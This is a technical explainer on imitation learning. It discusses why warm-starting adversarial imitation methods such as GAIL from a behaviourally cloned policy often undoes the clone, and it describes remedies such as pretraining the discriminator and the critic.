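# Combining behavioural cloning with inverse reinforcement learning: why it is hard and what has been tried

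## Cloning, reward learning and the reasons to join them

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. This suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, calls designing controllers for robots and virtual characters by hand notoriously difficult. It can also be hard to write a numerical score that captures good walking. Behavioural cloning (BC) copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, much as an image classifier learns labels. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a score that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a controller to do well on it. BC takes little compute but is often brittle. IRL copes better with mistakes, though it usually needs a great deal of practice in the environment. An obvious way to combine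 them is to start with one and finish with the other, but this has proved harder than it looks.

### The running example

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot and a standard benchmark. At each time step, its state $s$ is 11 numbers that describe its posture and motion. The controller picks an action $a$, which consists of three joint torques, and the simulator computes the next state. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward $r(s,a)$ scores each step, roughly for moving forward without falling. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy.

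Demonstrations are state-action pairs from an expert policy $\pi_E$, without rewards. The learner's shortfall under the true, unseen reward is $J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)$, which *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls the imitation gap.

The numbers in the example come from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). Its Hopper expert, trained on the true reward, scores about 3,571, and a random policy scores about 14. The smallest Hopper dataset has four recorded runs of about 50 pairs each, or about 200 in total.

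### Cloning and compounding errors

Cloning chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Over $N$ pairs, the loss is minus the mean log-probability of the expert's actions:

$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

If the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted torque, this amounts to least-squares regression. Training never touches the simulator.

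The weakness of cloning is that its loss covers only states the expert visited. Suppose the cloned Hopper pushes off slightly wrong and tilts to an angle that none of the 200 pairs contain. The network has to extrapolate, so the next push is probably worse, and the robot drifts further from its data. This drift is known as the compounding-error problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If each step costs at most 1, a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states can incur up to $T^2\epsilon$ extra cost over $T$ steps. The chance of having slipped by step $t$ is at most about $\epsilon t$, and a policy that has slipped may incur the full cost at every later step, so summing $\epsilon t$ over $T$ steps gives something of order $\epsilon T^2$. For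 example, a policy that is right 99.9% of the time and never recovers from a slip loses, on average, about 5 steps out of 100 or about 370 out of 1,000. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise describes the quadratic term as the inability to get back on track.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed how return depends on the number of demonstrations, instead of taking $\epsilon$ as given. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed for cloning with the log loss above grows only linearly with the horizon, provided that the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the normalised gap in return between the expert and the cloned policy did not grow with the horizon.

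But that proof requires the learner to match the expert in a strict probabilistic distance, and Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this is impossible for deterministic experts with continuous actions such as torques. They construct stable control systems in which the execution error of any smooth deterministic imitator exceeds its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. On one such system, a controller that did nothing ended up with less error than every learned policy they tried. These are worst cases, and the same paper proves that plain cloning works when the expert's data spread widely enough over the states. The owner of a cloned Hopper therefore can't work out how bad the drift is from theory alone and has to run the robot to find out.

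The remedies have different requirements. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) has the policy output a short sequence of actions and changes how the expert collects data. Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. This works well if the expert is available to answer whenever needed. IRL needs access to the environment but no further help from the expert.

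### Inferring a reward, and why many rewards fit

IRL tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and looks for a good policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that the problem is "inverse" because the data contain no rewards.

The answer is never unique. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the expert's included. Doubling a reward changes nothing about which policy is best. A subtler family comes from adding a state potential: take any bounded function $\Psi(s)$ and define

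$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \Psi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Along a run the added terms cancel in pairs, and only $-\Psi(s_0)$ remains. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. A reward altered in this way is a shaped reward. Watson, Huang and Heess, in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), note that recovering the true reward takes demonstrations from two different environments or discount factors, even in the better-behaved setting where the expert's policy includes some deliberate randomness. Few people teaching one robot one task have that. And in states the expert never visited, the demonstrations barely constrain the reward.

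For imitation this matters less than one might fear. Write $J_r$ for expected return under a candidate reward $r$ from some class $\mathcal{R}$, and consider the game

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\; J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)$$

The reward player picks the reward under which the expert beats the learner by the most, and the policy player reduces that margin. If the true reward lies in $\mathcal{R}$, the inner maximum is at least as large as the imitation gap, so a policy that brings the maximum to zero matches the expert under the true reward, whichever one that is. The solution is a saddle point, a policy and a reward such that neither player gains by changing alone.

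Swamy and colleagues prove that a policy with an error of $\epsilon$ per step in this game loses at most order $\epsilon T$ in return, whereas methods that match the expert purely offline can lose order $\epsilon T^2$. Their example is a cliff, and the equivalent in Hopper is a policy that topples at the first step in 1% of its 1,000-step runs. On the expert's data, this is a 1% error at one step in a thousand, which barely changes a loss averaged over steps. In the learner's own runs, the robot is on the floor in 1% of all states, and a reward function can penalise every one of them. However, a small $\epsilon$ is harder to reach in the game than in regression, so the two bounds are not directly comparable.

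### One round of GAIL

Older IRL algorithms solved a full reinforcement-learning problem for each candidate reward. Adversarial imitation learning (AIL) instead alternates between small updates to the policy and the reward. Its best-known form is Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which matches the policy's occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ to the expert's. This measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. One round on Hopper goes as follows.

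1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its state-action pairs, 50,000 of them in Ho and Ermon's setup.
2. Train the discriminator, a classifier $D(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner and not from the expert. This is a gradient step on an ordinary classification loss.
3. Turn its output into a reward, $r(s,a) = -\log D(s,a)$. A pair that looks 99% like the learner earns 0.01, an undecided pair 0.69, and a pair that looks 99% like the expert 4.6. (Where the classifier outputs the probability of the expert instead, the same reward reads $-\log(1-D)$.)
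4. Update the critic, the network that estimates long-run return under this reward, and use its estimates to move the policy towards better-scoring actions. Ho and Ermon cap how far the policy may move in one round, because the estimates are noisy.

The loop then repeats with fresh runs, because the old reward was based on the old policy's behaviour. If the discriminator were always optimal, the policy would be minimising the distance between its own occupancy measure and the expert's, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In practice, each network's target changes as the other trains, so the pair can oscillate.

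### The KL-regularised policy update

How far a policy moves per round will matter a good deal later, and one version of the policy step has an exact formula. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the critic's estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Choose the new policy to maximise the expected $Q$ minus a penalty for leaving the old policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\;-\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

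The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and the temperature $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\,Q(s,a)\big),\qquad \eta = 1/\tau$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. Watson and colleagues build their method on this update; Kang proves the special case in which the old policy is uniform and $\tau=1$.

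Suppose cloning gives the expert's action probability 0.9 and some other action 0.1, and the critic wrongly rates the other action higher by 1. The update multiplies the 9 to 1 odds in favour of the expert's action by $e^{-\eta}$. After a single update, the probability of the expert's action falls to 0.77 with $\eta=1$ and to 0.06 with $\eta=5$. The other action becomes more probable than the expert's once $\eta$ times the critic's error exceeds $\ln 9$, about 2.2.

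### What each method costs, and what a combination promises

| Method | Environment during training | Expert during training | Worst-case growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | no | no | $\epsilon T^2$ |
| GAIL and related games | yes | no | $\epsilon T$ |
| DAgger | yes | yes | $u\,\epsilon T$ |

Here $u$ is the largest loss in performance that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and $\epsilon$ is a different error in each row.

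In Ho and Ermon's experiments on Hopper, a policy cloned from four recorded runs scored 51, barely above random, while GAIL scored 3,614 with the same number of runs, level with the expert. But GAIL also used 25 million simulator steps (500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs), and cloning used none. More demonstrations closed most of the gap, with cloning scoring 3,384 when given 25 runs. On Reacher, a simulated arm that moves to a target, cloning did better than GAIL. With four runs, cloning scored −11 and GAIL −67, compared with −4 for the expert and −43 for random actions.

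Individual scores in these results deserve some caution. On the two-legged Walker, the cloned policy's score fell from 5,947 with 11 runs to 1,264 with 18, although extra data should not make it worse. The cloning baseline also used 30% of its pairs for validation rather than training, which is a real handicap when there are only 200.

Ideally, a combined method would learn its initial policy from the demonstrations, without using the simulator, and then use simulator time only to correct what cloning gets wrong. Ho and Ermon proposed this in their closing discussion, where they said they believed they could "significantly improve learning speed for our algorithm by initializing policy parameters with behavioral cloning". They claimed only faster learning, not a better final policy, and they did not test the idea, since every network in their experiments started from random weights. Faster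 learning would matter most on a physical robot, where most laboratories could not run 25 million steps.

There are three main ways to attempt it.

- **Clone first, then fine-tune.** GAIL or a similar method starts from the cloned policy instead of a random one. The discriminator and critic still start untrained, and their early errors can undo the cloning, which is the main reason Watson and colleagues give for the rarity of hybrids.
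- **Train on both losses at once.** The policy minimises $\alpha L_{\mathrm{BC}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{AIL}}$, where $L_{\mathrm{AIL}}$ is the adversarial loss and the cloning weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 (pure adversarial training) to 1 (pure cloning). Someone has to choose $\alpha$, and perhaps change it during training.
- **Derive the reward from the cloned policy.** The KL-regularised update also runs backwards. Put the cloned policy in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{new}}$ and a neutral starting policy $\pi_0$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, take logarithms, and $Q(s,a)$ equals $\tau\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a\mid s)/\pi_0(a\mid s)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the state. Watson and colleagues use that log-ratio as a shaped reward under which the cloned policy is already optimal, and so do without a discriminator.

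## How adversarial training undoes a cloned policy

Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, ran the experiment that Ho and Ermon had only proposed. They cloned a policy, started GAIL from it, and compared the result with cloning alone and with GAIL from random weights. They used five simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, HalfCheetah and Reacher. They trained each method with three random seeds, and each score in the table is the average of 60 test runs, 20 per seed.

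| Robot | Random actions | Cloning | GAIL from random weights | Cloning, then GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 15 | 1,776 | 3,036 | 14 | 3,593 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 789 | 6,718 | 712 | 6,513 |
| Ant | −327 | 2,967 | 2,733 | 1,238 | 4,067 |
| HalfCheetah | −923 | −389 | 4,547 | 3,808 | 4,501 |
| Reacher | −137 | −87 | −9.8 | −9.8 | −3.9 |

Hopper was the worst case. Cloning had brought it about halfway from random behaviour to the expert, and GAIL training erased all of that gain. The 60 runs varied by only about 30 points around their average of 14, so all three seeds must have failed. Ant lost more than half of its cloned score. Walker2d stayed near its cloned score, while GAIL from random weights reached the expert's level. HalfCheetah and Reacher improved greatly on their cloned scores, but HalfCheetah finished below plain GAIL, with a wide spread, and Reacher tied with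 it.

These scores measure final performance, whereas Ho and Ermon had predicted only faster learning. The cloned start may have saved some practice on Reacher, but a policy that ends at 14 has not learned faster in any useful sense.

Jena and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. Performance dropped to zero after the cloning stage and never recovered. On Car Racing, where the policy's only input is images of the track, GAIL scored 595 when it started from a cloned policy and 420 when it started from scratch. They argue that GAIL from scratch has to learn to interpret images from a noisy reward, which makes this task much harder for it than the robot tasks. But cloning alone scored 695, so the adversarial phase still made the policy worse on average. The spread around the 595 is 263, so the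 order of the three methods is uncertain.

### How common the loss is

Total collapse does not seem to be the usual outcome. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks with randomly drawn settings, one of which was whether to pre-train by cloning. The cloned policy usually deteriorated quickly at the start of adversarial training, and the overall gain from pre-training was very small in most environments. Their score averages ten evaluations spread over training, so a lasting head start would have raised it.

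The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. Orsini and colleagues compared well-performing configurations with each other after a large search, whereas Jena and colleagues built their baselines on one public codebase. Apparently, a well-tuned system recovers from the early drop in performance but by then has gained little from cloning, while a less carefully tuned system may never recover.

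The task probably matters too. In the table, the cloned start did worst on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and Orsini and colleagues point out that a run on any of these ends early if the robot falls over. Once the first updates have damaged the policy, its runs are short and contain little except the moments before a fall, which makes recovery slow. This can't be the full explanation, because a random policy also falls over and GAIL still learns when it starts from one. The pattern also comes from five tasks, and nobody predicted it.

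Jena and colleagues cite an earlier case from Sasaki (2019), in *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning for Continuous Control*, where GAIL initialised with a cloned policy did worse than GAIL trained from scratch. The problem also occurs in methods without GAIL's discriminator. Watson and colleagues tried cloned starts with IQ-Learn, which leaves the reward implicit in its critic, and PPIL (proximal point imitation learning), which solves a dual form of the game. In both cases the policy quickly unlearned the cloning, and any initial benefit was negligible or temporary.

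The most recent test is in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). On eight simulated control tasks, with three seeds each, AIL converged about as fast from a cloned policy as from a random one. The runs that started from a cloned policy were also unstable, particularly on Cartpole Swingup, where a cart has to swing up a pole, and Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins an object. The paper gives learning curves but no summary statistics for this comparison, so "about as fast" is a visual judgement.

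### What one bad update does

The earlier two-action example of the KL-regularised update shows how an untrained critic can do this much harm. In that example, a critic that favoured the wrong action by 1 cut the clone's probability of the right action from 0.9 to 0.77 in one update with $\eta = 1$. With $\eta = 3$, the probability would fall to 0.31. The update depends only on the difference between the critic's estimates for the two actions, because a constant added to both cancels out. In an untrained network, that difference is arbitrary.

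An untrained critic is as likely to favour the right action as a wrong one, but for a good clone the helpful and harmful effects don't cancel out over many states.

| Probability of the right action before the update | $\eta$ | After, if the critic favours the right action by 1 | After, if it favours the wrong action by 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (clone) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 (clone) | 3 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
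| 0.5 (random start) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (random start) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the early rounds of adversarial training, the critic may be no better than chance. Updating on its feedback tends to make a cloned policy worse, because the clone can lose much more performance than it can gain. GAIL started from random weights goes through the same early rounds, but its policy doesn't get worse on average because it has no skill to lose.

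Small changes in these probabilities have a large effect over a run. Suppose Hopper must take the right action ten times in a row to complete a hop. It succeeds 35% of the time at 0.9 per step, about 7% of the time at 0.77, and less than once in 100,000 attempts at 0.31. The failed attempts also take the robot into states outside the demonstrations, where cloning gave the policy no guidance.

The harm can also build up over rounds. The update penalises the policy for moving away from the previous round's policy, which after the first round is no longer the clone. If the critic repeats its error, three rounds with $\eta = 1$ do exactly as much damage as one round with $\eta = 3$. Small steps therefore help only if the critic improves between rounds. If the penalty were for moving away from the clone itself, the same repeated error would leave the probability at 0.77 after any number of rounds.

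Many algorithms instead regularise with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting randomly. This replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ in the formula with a uniform policy, which removes the clone's 9 to 1 odds. With $\eta = 1$, the same critic error would then leave the right action with a probability of 0.27 after a full update. Real implementations only take a gradient step in that direction, so the cloned behaviour is lost more slowly, but the target still doesn't depend on the clone. Watson and colleagues found that fine-tuning a clone with a uniform reference policy led to divergence, even though their reward made the clone optimal by construction. Switching to a KL penalty towards the clone mitigated the problem.

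### Discriminator, critic or network

Orsini and colleagues attribute the early deterioration to updates from a randomly initialised critic and discriminator, while Watson and colleagues attribute it to randomly initialised rewards. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group's runs can separate the effect of a bad reward from that of a bad critic. In IQ-Learn, the reward is implicit in the critic, so if one is bad, the other is too.

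An untrained discriminator does not fully explain why adversarial training undoes a cloned policy. Its output is close to 0.5 for every state-action pair, so every pair earns a reward of roughly 0.69, plus small differences unrelated to the expert. The critic adds up those differences over many steps and so values some actions above others. Jena and colleagues tried training the discriminator before starting GAIL. To make the comparison fairer, they trained it to tell the expert's runs from those of the cloned policy. The policy still ended at 14 on Hopper.

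That result is not conclusive, because a trained discriminator can still be uninformative. If it classifies all of the clone's behaviour as the learner's with near certainty, every pair the clone produces earns about 0.01 and the reward is nearly flat again. A very good clone could also flatten the reward, but at 0.69, because the discriminator could hardly distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Whether either happened on Hopper is unknown.

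Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019) include a test without a learned reward in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*. In a comparison run for their method, Cycle-of-Learning, they cloned a policy from human demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad by firing its thrusters. They then trained the policy on the task's true reward with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. DDPG shifts each action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, but the cloning stage had not trained the critic, and DDPG's standard loss has no penalty for leaving the old policy.

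Returns started below the clone's and recovered only to about the same level, with wide variation between the three seeds. The score averaged −57 over training, compared with −49 for the clone. The standard errors are 50 and 28, so these averages alone don't establish a loss. The initial drop in the learning curves is better evidence, and so is the average score of 153 for DDPG without any cloning. However, the plain DDPG runs came from a separate public implementation and may have differed in more than their starting policy. If the curves include the exploration noise that DDPG normally adds to its actions, that noise also explains some of the initial drop. But the reward was correct from the first step, so an untrained reward cannot be the whole cause of the drop.

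A second run from the same paper gives more direct evidence about the critic's role. Goecks and colleagues trained both policy and critic on the demonstrations before any practice, again with the true reward, but never used a cloning loss. The policy started well and kept pace with their full method for the first few hundred thousand steps. It then deteriorated steadily, with several catastrophic drops, and its average over training was −106. Pretraining the critic seems to prevent the early drop in performance but not later ones. This is still only indirect evidence about cloned policies, because the policy in this run learned from the critic and was never a clone.

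The critic stays unreliable for some time after cloning because a confident clone does nearly the same thing each time it reaches a given state, so its runs contain almost no information about the alternatives. The critic can learn the value of the clone's own actions but has to extrapolate for all the others. The update then moves the policy towards whichever action has the highest estimate, which favours actions the critic has overestimated. Watson and colleagues describe the same tendency to favour unseen actions as the main difficulty in reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, and the first rounds after cloning probably resemble that setting. New runs will eventually include the overrated action and correct its estimate, but by then the policy has moved towards it.

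A bad starting reward also does harm, separately from any effect of the critic. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of AIL that both started from a cloned policy, one with a random initial reward and the other with a reward initialised from the clone. The second version learned faster and more stably across the eight tasks, even though their algorithm does not pre-train the critic. None of these studies compares all four combinations of trained and untrained reward and critic using the same cloned policy. That comparison would show how much the reward and the critic each contribute.

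Jena and colleagues favour a third explanation, based on research in supervised learning where networks that start from earlier training generalise worse than randomly initialised ones, even when both reach similar training losses. The parallel is reasonable, because their cloning stage used 70% of the demonstrations and kept the rest for validation, whereas GAIL then used all of them. But they don't test the explanation. It could explain the result on HalfCheetah, which ended somewhat short of plain GAIL. It doesn't fit Hopper, because somewhat worse generalisation should not reduce a policy to the level of random actions. It also doesn't explain why a policy would deteriorate as soon as adversarial training begins. The comparison by Xu and colleagues counts against it too, since both of their versions had a warm-started policy network and a better reward was enough to speed up learning.

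Network design may help explain why the losses were so severe in the robot experiments of Jena and colleagues. Their policy and value estimate shared two hidden layers of 64 units, with a separate output layer for each. Cloning trains the shared layers to predict the expert's actions. If the value output is still untrained when GAIL begins, its errors are large, and correcting them changes the layers that the policy depends on. The policy could drift even if the reward were identical for every action. All of these experiments used shared networks, so the results can't show how much difference sharing made. Sharing isn't necessary for the damage, because DDPG keeps the policy and critic in separate networks and the lander's policy still got worse.

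One more candidate follows from the mathematics of bell-curve policies, and none of these experiments isolates it. For a policy with mean $\mu$ and width $\sigma$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

Sampled actions typically lie about $\sigma$ away from the mean, so the gradient is typically about $1/\sigma$ in size. If cloning also fits $\sigma$ and the expert was consistent, $\sigma$ ends up small. For the same error in the critic, a clone with $\sigma = 0.05$ then gets gradients about 20 times as large as a policy with $\sigma = 1$. Limiting how far the policy may move per round contains this effect, so it is worth checking that the limit works before fine-tuning a clone.

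### Proposition 1: reward error and policy error

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation for the disappointing results, in their Proposition 1. It applies to an idealised version of clone-then-fine-tune with finitely many states and actions, runs of $H$ steps, and rewards between 0 and 1. The policy starts as the clone $\pi_1$, and the first reward $r_1$ is random. In each round, the algorithm does three things.

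1. It computes the exact Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. It makes the KL-regularised update with step size $\eta$.
3. It chooses the reward under which the demonstrations beat the new policy by the largest margin.

After $K$ rounds it returns one of the $K$ policies at random, written $\bar\pi$. With $r^*$ for the true reward, the proposition bounds the imitation gap, with high probability, by

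$$
J(\pi_E)-J(\bar\pi)\;\le\;
\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\Big[\big(J_{r^*}(\pi_E)-J_{r^*}(\pi_1)\big)-\big(J_{r_1}(\pi_E)-J_{r_1}(\pi_1)\big)\Big]}_{\text{reward error}}
+\underbrace{\frac{1}{\eta K}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_1\big)\Big]}_{\text{policy error}}
+\frac{\eta H^3}{2}+\varepsilon_N
$$

The term $\eta H^3/2$ arises because the steps have finite size. The last term, $\varepsilon_N$, comes from having only $N$ expert runs and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

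The reward error compares the expert's lead over the clone under the true reward with the same lead under the random initial reward. It appears only for the first round. From the second round on, the algorithm chooses the reward that maximizes the expert's lead over the current policy on the demonstrations. The lead under the true reward can't be larger, apart from sampling error, so driving down the lead under the chosen rewards also drives down the true one. The first reward has no such guarantee, so its mismatch with the true reward remains in the bound, divided by the number of rounds.

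The policy error measures how far the starting policy is from the expert's, and cloning reduces it. In the two-action example, with an expert that always picks the right action, the KL divergence per step is $-\ln 0.9$, about 0.11, for the clone and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for a random start. But cloning doesn't make $r_1$ any less random. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward error is the main bottleneck when only the policy is pre-trained.

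The proposition supports a weaker claim than that. It gives an upper bound on how bad the result can be, but doesn't show that the policy gets worse at any point. The reward error is also small after many rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, each of the two leads lies between $-H$ and $H$, so the reward error is at most $2H/K$. For runs of 1,000 steps, that is at most 200 points of return after 10 rounds and 4 points after 500. This error can matter early in training, but it can't explain a Hopper policy that still performs at the level of random actions when training ends.

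The relative sizes of the terms don't single out the reward either. Take the same 1,000 steps and 500 rounds, with the clone from the two-action example. Even with the best choice of $\eta$, the policy error and the step-size term add up to

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.105}{K}}\approx 20{,}500$$

The true gap can't exceed 1,000, so the bound is far too loose to be informative at this scale. The reward error, at most 4, is a negligible part of it. The reward error dominates the bound only if the problem is small or there are very many demonstrations.

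The reward error also depends on the quality of the clone, which is easy to miss in the formula. Write $d_h^{E}$ and $d_h^{1}$ for the probabilities that the expert and the clone visit a given state-action pair at step $h$. The bracket in the reward error then equals

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\big(d_h^{E}(s,a)-d_h^{1}(s,a)\big)\big(r^*(s,a)-r_1(s,a)\big)$$

The notation omits the rewards' dependence on the step for readability. If the clone visits the same pairs as the expert, the first factor is zero and the randomness of $r_1$ makes no difference. The term is large only when the reward is wrong and the clone also strays from the expert's path, so better cloning also reduces the reward error.

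For someone about to fine-tune a clone, the proposition's most important limit is probably its assumption of exact Q-values, which leaves the untrained critic out of the analysis. Under this assumption, the critic in the two-action example can rate the wrong action higher only if the current reward makes that action better in the long run. The proposition therefore can't explain why the lander's policy deteriorated under a correct reward.

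In practice, the bracketed mismatch can also be much larger than the theory allows. Xu and colleagues measured it on six of their tasks with a randomly initialised reward and found values from 2.7 to 57 per step. The proposition assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which can't produce more than 2 per step, so its $2H/K$ limit on early damage does not apply to the networks in their experiments.

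## Preparing the reward, the critic and the policy before fine-tuning

Much of the early damage to a cloned policy comes from starting fine-tuning with an untrained discriminator and critic, so an obvious remedy is to train both before updating the policy. Training starts with the discriminator, which needs only the demonstrations and some runs of the cloned policy. The critic follows because it learns to estimate the sum of the discriminator's rewards.

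### The discriminator

The basic procedure is to run the frozen clone in the simulator and train the discriminator to distinguish those runs from the demonstrations. Fine-tuning then starts with a reward that reflects differences between the clone and the expert, instead of the discriminator's random initial weights.

Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *OLLIE*. They used GAIL to fine-tune policies from three methods that learn from recorded data alone. With a random discriminator, all three policies got worse at the start. This initial drop disappeared when they collected more than 100 runs of each policy and trained the discriminator thoroughly on them before fine-tuning.

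This seems to contradict the earlier Hopper experiment, where training the discriminator against the clone made no difference and the policy still ended at 14. The results may differ because the Hopper policy shared layers with an untrained value estimate, and a better discriminator does not protect those layers. Training a discriminator too well can also cause problems.

To see why, write $z$ for the discriminator's raw score, which is higher for pairs that look like the learner's, so that $D = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The GAIL reward is then

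$$r = -\log D = \log(1+e^{-z})$$

Two pairs with raw scores of 0 and 2 get rewards of 0.69 and 0.13, a difference of 0.57. If further training raises both scores by 5, the rewards fall to 0.0067 and 0.0009, and the difference shrinks by a factor of about 100. The discriminator still ranks the pairs in the same order, but the policy gets almost no extra reward for preferring the better one. Many implementations rescale rewards or advantages, which enlarges the difference again along with any noise. A deeper problem is that once a classifier separates the two datasets perfectly, training does little to make it rank the learner's pairs correctly, since its loss is near zero for many different rankings.

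The warm-up should therefore be fairly short. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applies adversarial imitation to image generators, freezes the policy for only the first 25 of 400 training steps. For a robot, a sensible check is to look at the discriminator's outputs on runs of the clone that were held back from its training. If nearly all of them are above 0.99, the warm-up was too long.

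Yue and colleagues say the 100-run warm-up is too demanding to be practical. On Hopper it would take at most 100,000 simulator steps, as many as two of the 500 rounds in Ho and Ermon's setup, so the objection is weak in simulation. It matters more on a physical robot, where the runs take time and the clone may fall in many of them.

### A discriminator that matches the policy from the start

OLLIE avoids the warm-up runs by calculating a suitable discriminator from the recorded data, which consists of the expert's runs and, usually, a larger set of imperfect runs from other policies. The occupancy measure is $\rho_E$ in the expert data and $\rho_O$ in the pooled data.

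1. Train a classifier $d(s,a)$ to tell expert pairs from pooled pairs. At its optimum, $d/(1-d)$ equals $\rho_E/\rho_O$, which is how much more common a pair is in the expert data.
2. Find a weight $y(s,a)$ for each pair, equal to $\rho^*/\rho_O$, where $\rho^*$ is the occupancy measure of the policy that OLLIE aims for. That policy should visit pairs typical of the expert, and its visits have to be consistent with how the environment moves from state to state. The weights come from a saddle-point problem that needs only recorded transitions.
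3. Clone the pooled data, with each pair weighted by $y$.
4. Combine the two networks into GAIL's first discriminator:

$$D_0(s,a) = \frac{y}{\,y + d/(1-d)\,}$$

The last formula is GAIL's optimal discriminator, $\rho^*/(\rho^*+\rho_E)$, with the numerator and denominator divided by $\rho_O$. Suppose a pair is four times as common in the expert data as in the pooled data. If it is also four times as common under the new policy, then $D_0 = 0.5$ and the reward is the neutral 0.69. If it is only as common under the policy as in the pooled data, $D_0$ is 0.2 and the reward rises to 1.61, which encourages more visits. If it is eight times as common under the policy, the reward falls to 0.41.

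In the tests without fine-tuning, OLLIE beat all its competitors in 20 of 24 combinations of task and data quality. On Hopper, with one expert run and 1,000 runs of random quality, it scored 71 on a scale where the expert scores about 100, while cloning the single expert run scored 18. Yue and colleagues report no unlearning during fine-tuning, and the policy often reached the expert's level within ten runs. OLLIE also learned two image-based robot arm tasks that GAIL failed to learn from scratch.

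Part of this success comes from a better starting policy, so the 100-run experiment is cleaner evidence for the discriminator itself. The method also has a weak point in step 4, because $D_0$ matches the ideal policy $\rho^*$, but the policy that enters the simulator is a network fitted to a finite dataset and will drift in the usual way. Where it drifts, both $d$ and $y$ have to extrapolate. These experiments also supplied 1,000 imperfect runs, which someone with only four expert runs would not have. Once fine-tuning begins, OLLIE is ordinary GAIL, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that it has GAIL's usual problems of sample inefficiency and instability.

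### The critic

Before fine-tuning changes the policy, the critic can be trained either on the returns in the demonstrations or on data collected by running the cloned policy.

Jelley, Devlin and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take the first route, using a dataset that includes the true rewards. For each recorded pair, they add up the discounted rewards to the end of the run and train the critic to predict that total by ordinary regression, while also cloning the policy. Standard critic training builds each estimate from the estimate at the next step, so information about a late reward travels backwards slowly. In their four-state example, regression made the values correct after one pass through the data instead of three. On standard benchmarks, this pretraining more than halved training time and made training more stable. They conclude that pretraining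 the critic as well as the policy is crucial.

They also describe two limits. A single recorded return is a noisy estimate if the environment or the policy is random, so they allow a blend with the one-step estimate:

$$\tilde R = (1-\lambda)R + \lambda\big(r+\gamma Q(s',a')\big)$$

The other limit is that regression on returns can easily overestimate the values of actions missing from the data. Jelley and colleagues found that adding a penalty to keep these values low helped when demonstrations were few.

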